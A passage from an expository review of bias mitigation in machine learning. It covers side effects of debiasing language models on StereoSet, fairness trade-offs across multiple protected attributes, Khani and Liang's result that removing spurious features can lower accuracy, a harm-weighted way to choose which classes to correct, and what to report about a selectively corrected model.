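Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects in ten language models from seven families, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. All have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The study covers gender, race, religion and profession. In each experiment, Chand and colleagues targeted one of these biases and measured all four. They compared four methods:

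- **Logit steering** finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates, for example, "He is" from "She is". It then removes that component from the activations in the second-to-last layer.
- **Activation patching** removes the same component from the last five layers.
- **BiasEdit** changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally likely.
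- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid the bias, with examples of neutral statements.

The test was StereoSet, with 2,123 examples. Each has an opening sentence and three possible continuations: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is unrelated. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds at least one of the related continuations more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 means no preference. A combined score, ICAT, rewards coherence and neutrality together:

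ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72.

The 160 experiments cover every combination of ten models, four methods and four target biases. Each gives one result for the targeted bias and three for the others. The combined score improved significantly on the target in 33 of the 160 experiments (20.6%), and worsened significantly in about 151 of the 480 untargeted results (31.5%). When race was the target, the score fell by an average of 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on profession. When profession was the target, the score on profession fell by 3.16.

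The combined score can fall without any increase in bias. If the LMS in the example fell from 90 to 80, the combined score would drop from 72 to 64 even if stereotyping did not change. Average coherence did fall in seven of the ten models. Chand and colleagues plot many runs that reduced the targeted stereotype and strengthened others, but they do not report how often this happened.

The methods were also weak, reducing the targeted stereotype score in slightly under half of all runs. BiasEdit did so in 72.5% of its runs, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. BiasEdit's figure may be inflated because its training examples also came from StereoSet. Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between social concepts inside the models, but they had no control that removed a random direction instead, so some of the harm may come from disturbing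 the model at all. Religion had the largest changes for better and worse, but it had only 78 examples, so a single changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

Correcting bias for some groups can also reduce it for others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) corrected three small models for gender and race only, and their scores also improved on religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested several corrections on diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many positions at once. Every correction lowered the average bias across 11 social categories, but the ranking of the categories mostly stayed the same. Age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability had the strongest biases before correction and usually afterwards.

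Evidence from simpler classifiers is less encouraging. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) applied 11 correction methods to five datasets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. They corrected for one attribute, such as sex, and measured fairness on another, such as race. Fairness on the other attribute fell in 57.5% of cases on average, ranging from 22.5% to 88.3% depending on the method. The fall was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases.

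One of the worst methods changes decisions the model is unsure about to favour the disadvantaged group. If the developer targets sex, white women gain and non-white men lose, which widens the gap between races. Harm was less common when the two attributes were positively correlated, because correcting for one then tends to help the other.

This overlap makes selection by social category different from selection by object class. Every loan applicant has both a sex and a race, so changing a decision because of one also affects the figures for the other. A correction for skis has no such direct link to zebras. Consistent with this, average precision on the untreated object classes in COCO-Stuff hardly changed. The methods may explain part of the contrast, because Singh and colleagues kept training on all the classes, while three of the four language-model methods involved no training that could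 protect the untargeted biases. Chand and colleagues also targeted each bias in turn instead of starting with the strongest, so their results are evidence about partial correction, not about whether ranking biases by strength is a good way to choose which to correct.

When there are only a few attributes, it may be better to correct for all of them than to select some. Chen and colleagues found that correcting for two attributes together lowered accuracy by 2.4%, compared with 2.1% for one. But the loss in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

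### Why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy

A correction can harm some groups even if it removes exactly the shortcut it targets. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models in which the core features fully determine the label and the shortcut adds no information.

The cause is a shortage of training data. When a model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training tends to find the set with the smallest sum of squares, and removing a shortcut changes which set that is. One of their examples has three core features:

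- label: y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃
- shortcut: s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃
- the only training example: z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2

Without the shortcut, the smallest solution puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and predicts 2z₁. With the shortcut, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. It then predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The weight on z₂ happens to be correct, but the weight on z₃ has the wrong sign. The table shows both models applied to two invented groups.

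| Group | True label | Prediction with the shortcut | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: z = (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B: z = (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the shortcut raises the squared error in group A from 0 to 4 and lowers it in group B from 16 to 4. The average error rises if group A makes up more than three quarters of the test data.

Khani and Liang also prove that removing the shortcut can increase the error even when the data is balanced so that the shortcut and the label are independent in both training and test data. Whether it does depends on how the core features vary, including in directions that the training data never covered.

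They found a similar pattern in neural networks. One network learned from 1,000 labelled celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
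| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26 points, but accuracy fell in the two groups that contain about two thirds of the people, so whether the result is a success depends on which errors matter more.

In a classifier for toxic comments, the shortcuts were 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". Hiding these terms raised accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" by 19 points but lowered it on toxic ones by 40. Some of the original labels were biased, so some of the lost accuracy was not worth keeping.

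More training data reduces the problem. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can help too. Khani and Liang used the model with the shortcut to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the shortcut on those labels. Average accuracy at detecting lipstick recovered to 83.2%, but accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings stayed at 85.2%.

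### Is it acceptable to leave some classes biased?

One argument for selective mitigation is that budgets are limited. If classes are equally common and their errors equally serious, correcting those that depend most on shortcuts first should prevent the most harm. Khani and Liang's results also give a reason to leave sound classes alone, since removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy. But this does not justify neglecting a class known to be biased.

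The main objection is that classes usually differ in ways the dependence score leaves out, such as how often a class occurs, how often its shortcut is missing and how serious a mistake would be. The people affected by the mistakes also usually have no say in where the developer sets the cutoff for correcting a class.

An invented hospital system shows how much this can matter. It looks for pneumothorax, which is rare and dangerous, and for age-related wear of the spine, which is common and mostly harmless. For each class, the expected harm from the shortcut is

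harm = N × q × g × c

where N is the number of images with the condition, q is the share of those images without the shortcut, g is the drop in recognition when the shortcut is missing, and c is the harm caused by one miss.

| Per 100,000 X-rays | Pneumothorax | Spinal wear |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the condition (N) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Share without the shortcut (q) | 80% | 30% |
| Recognised with the shortcut | 90% | 95% |
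| Recognised without it | 70% | 55% |
| Dependence (g) | 20 points | 40 points |
| Additional misses | 80 | 2,400 |
| Harm per miss (c) | 100 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 8,000 | 2,400 |

Spinal wear ranks first by both dependence on shortcuts and number of errors, so the budget argument holds if every miss counts the same. Pneumothorax ranks first by expected harm if one missed case is more than 30 times as bad as a missed case of spinal wear. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* similarly judges that failures on degenerative disease in bone X-rays are unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

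The ranking should also account for how well a correction works. If the available method would remove 20% of the harm for pneumothorax (1,600 units) and 90% for spinal wear (2,160 units), spinal wear would again rank first. If some classes take more time or money to correct than others, the developer should compare the harm prevented per hour or per dollar.

Expected harm is therefore a better basis for selection than dependence alone, but it needs more information. Rare classes have few test images, so g may be very uncertain for the classes where a miss is most serious. The figure of 100 is a value judgement, and using it in a calculation does not give patients a say, although they and their doctors can dispute a stated number. Ranking by dependence also involves a judgement, because it treats all classes as equally common and all errors as equally serious. None of the studies of selective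 correction described so far ranks classes by harm.

### What to report about a selectively corrected model

A developer should publish results for every class before and after the correction, including the untreated ones. Singh and colleagues give individual results only for the 20 treated classes. The average over 60 untreated classes fell by 0.2 points, which could mean that all of them lost a little or that one class lost 12 points. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that interpret X-rays, where the average can hide failure on a single finding. The developer should also report the number of images behind each result. Testing each of the 171 classes at the 5% level would flag about nine changes even if the correction had no effect.

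Results for a class should be split by whether the shortcut is present, because the overall score can rise while the score for one part falls, as happened for physical appearance. Comparisons between groups of people need the same mix of cases in each group, because otherwise a gap may only reflect harder cases in one group. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* therefore samples the same combinations of findings and labels for every demographic group.

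Evaluations should report both false positives and false negatives, because a correction can reduce one kind of error in a class by increasing the other. For toxic comments containing "gay", reporting only false positives would have made the correction look like a clear success.

The tests should also include groups in which several shortcuts point to the wrong class at once. Such images are rare, so the developer may have to collect or compose them. A guarantee based on single edits doesn't cover these images, or shortcuts that the developer never edited. Alavi derives such a guarantee, an upper limit on a model's error, by adding the model's ordinary error rate to the share of predictions that change when a shortcut is edited, adjusted for faulty edits. With an error rate of 5%, 3% of predictions changing and at most 10% of the edits faulty, the limit is 5% + 3% / 0.9, or about 8.3%, plus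 a margin for sampling error.

The report should state the rule for choosing which classes to treat, including the dependence score, the data behind it, the threshold or number of treated classes, and any weights for harm. It should also list the scores of the classes just below the cutoff. Singh and colleagues published the ratios of their 20 selected pairs but not of the classes they left out, so readers cannot tell how close "fork" came to being selected for correction.
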